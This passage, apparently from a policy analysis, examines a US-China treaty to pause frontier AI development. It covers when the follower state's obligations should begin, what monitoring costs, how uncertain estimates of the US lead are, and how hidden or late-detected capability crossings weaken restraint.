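The main advantage of a date is that governments need to detect only the leader's crossing, so the follower could not postpone its duty by hiding its progress. But the duty might slow a state that was still far from the danger. If it began at once, it would also double the follower's wait for each new level, and China could fairly say that the treaty locked in the American lead. Delaying the follower's duty by about *g* months gives the same result as a common level, and might be easier for both governments to accept.

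Technical help could persuade a follower to accept the same level or an early date. But if the help made the follower's research 10% faster, *k\** would fall from 4 months to 3.3.

Gan's results suggest that helping states pay for inspections could be valuable. In the main example, both states pause, and each will pay for monitoring only while monitoring costs less than the state gains from the agreement. The pause is sustainable for about 19 months, or between 25 and 26 months if the two states also commit to equal safety research and verify it. Halving the cost of monitoring raises the figure to almost 32 months.

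### Compounding, an uncertain lead and hidden crossings

The model treats every month of progress as equal, but later months may bring much larger gains in capability. In Gan's scenario, an unrestrained leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance from automated coding to systems better than any human expert, and only 3 months to cover the second half. A two-month gap would be minor at the start of that period and enormous at the end. If only the leader had doubled its speed through automation, a rule that halved that speed would just return it to the follower's pace. The follower would start gaining once it had automated its own research, unless its own duty had begun by then.

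Restraint also becomes more fragile with time, because states keep acquiring chips while they hold back. In Gan's scenario, a follower that secretly resumed work on the first day of a joint pause would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. If it waited a year, it would need 8.6 months, and if it waited two years, 5.7 months, even though the visible gap had not changed.

Because *k\** is proportional to *g*, a wrong estimate of the lead puts the wrong *k* in the treaty. If negotiators assumed a lead of seven months and set *k* at 5, but the lead was really four, the follower would be half a month ahead when its duty began. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a commentator's analysis from July, shows how uncertain the lead is. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best Chinese model matched American performance of about five months earlier, but on a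 rival index the lag was only a month and a half. The analysis also projects that Chinese models will need about 11 months to match the best American model of April 2026. This catch-up time equals the lag in the simple model, where both states move at the same speed, but the two differ when the leader is accelerating. A treaty needs the catch-up time, which has to be forecast.

If nobody notices when the follower crosses its level, the effect is the same as setting that level higher. Each month of delay in detecting the crossing adds 1 + λ months to *k*. With *g* = 4, *s* = 0.5, λ = 0 and a common level, inspectors would have four months to detect the crossing before the follower overtook the leader. If the leader's level were three months lower than the follower's, they would have one month. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities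 for a while, because a firm that breaks away can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.
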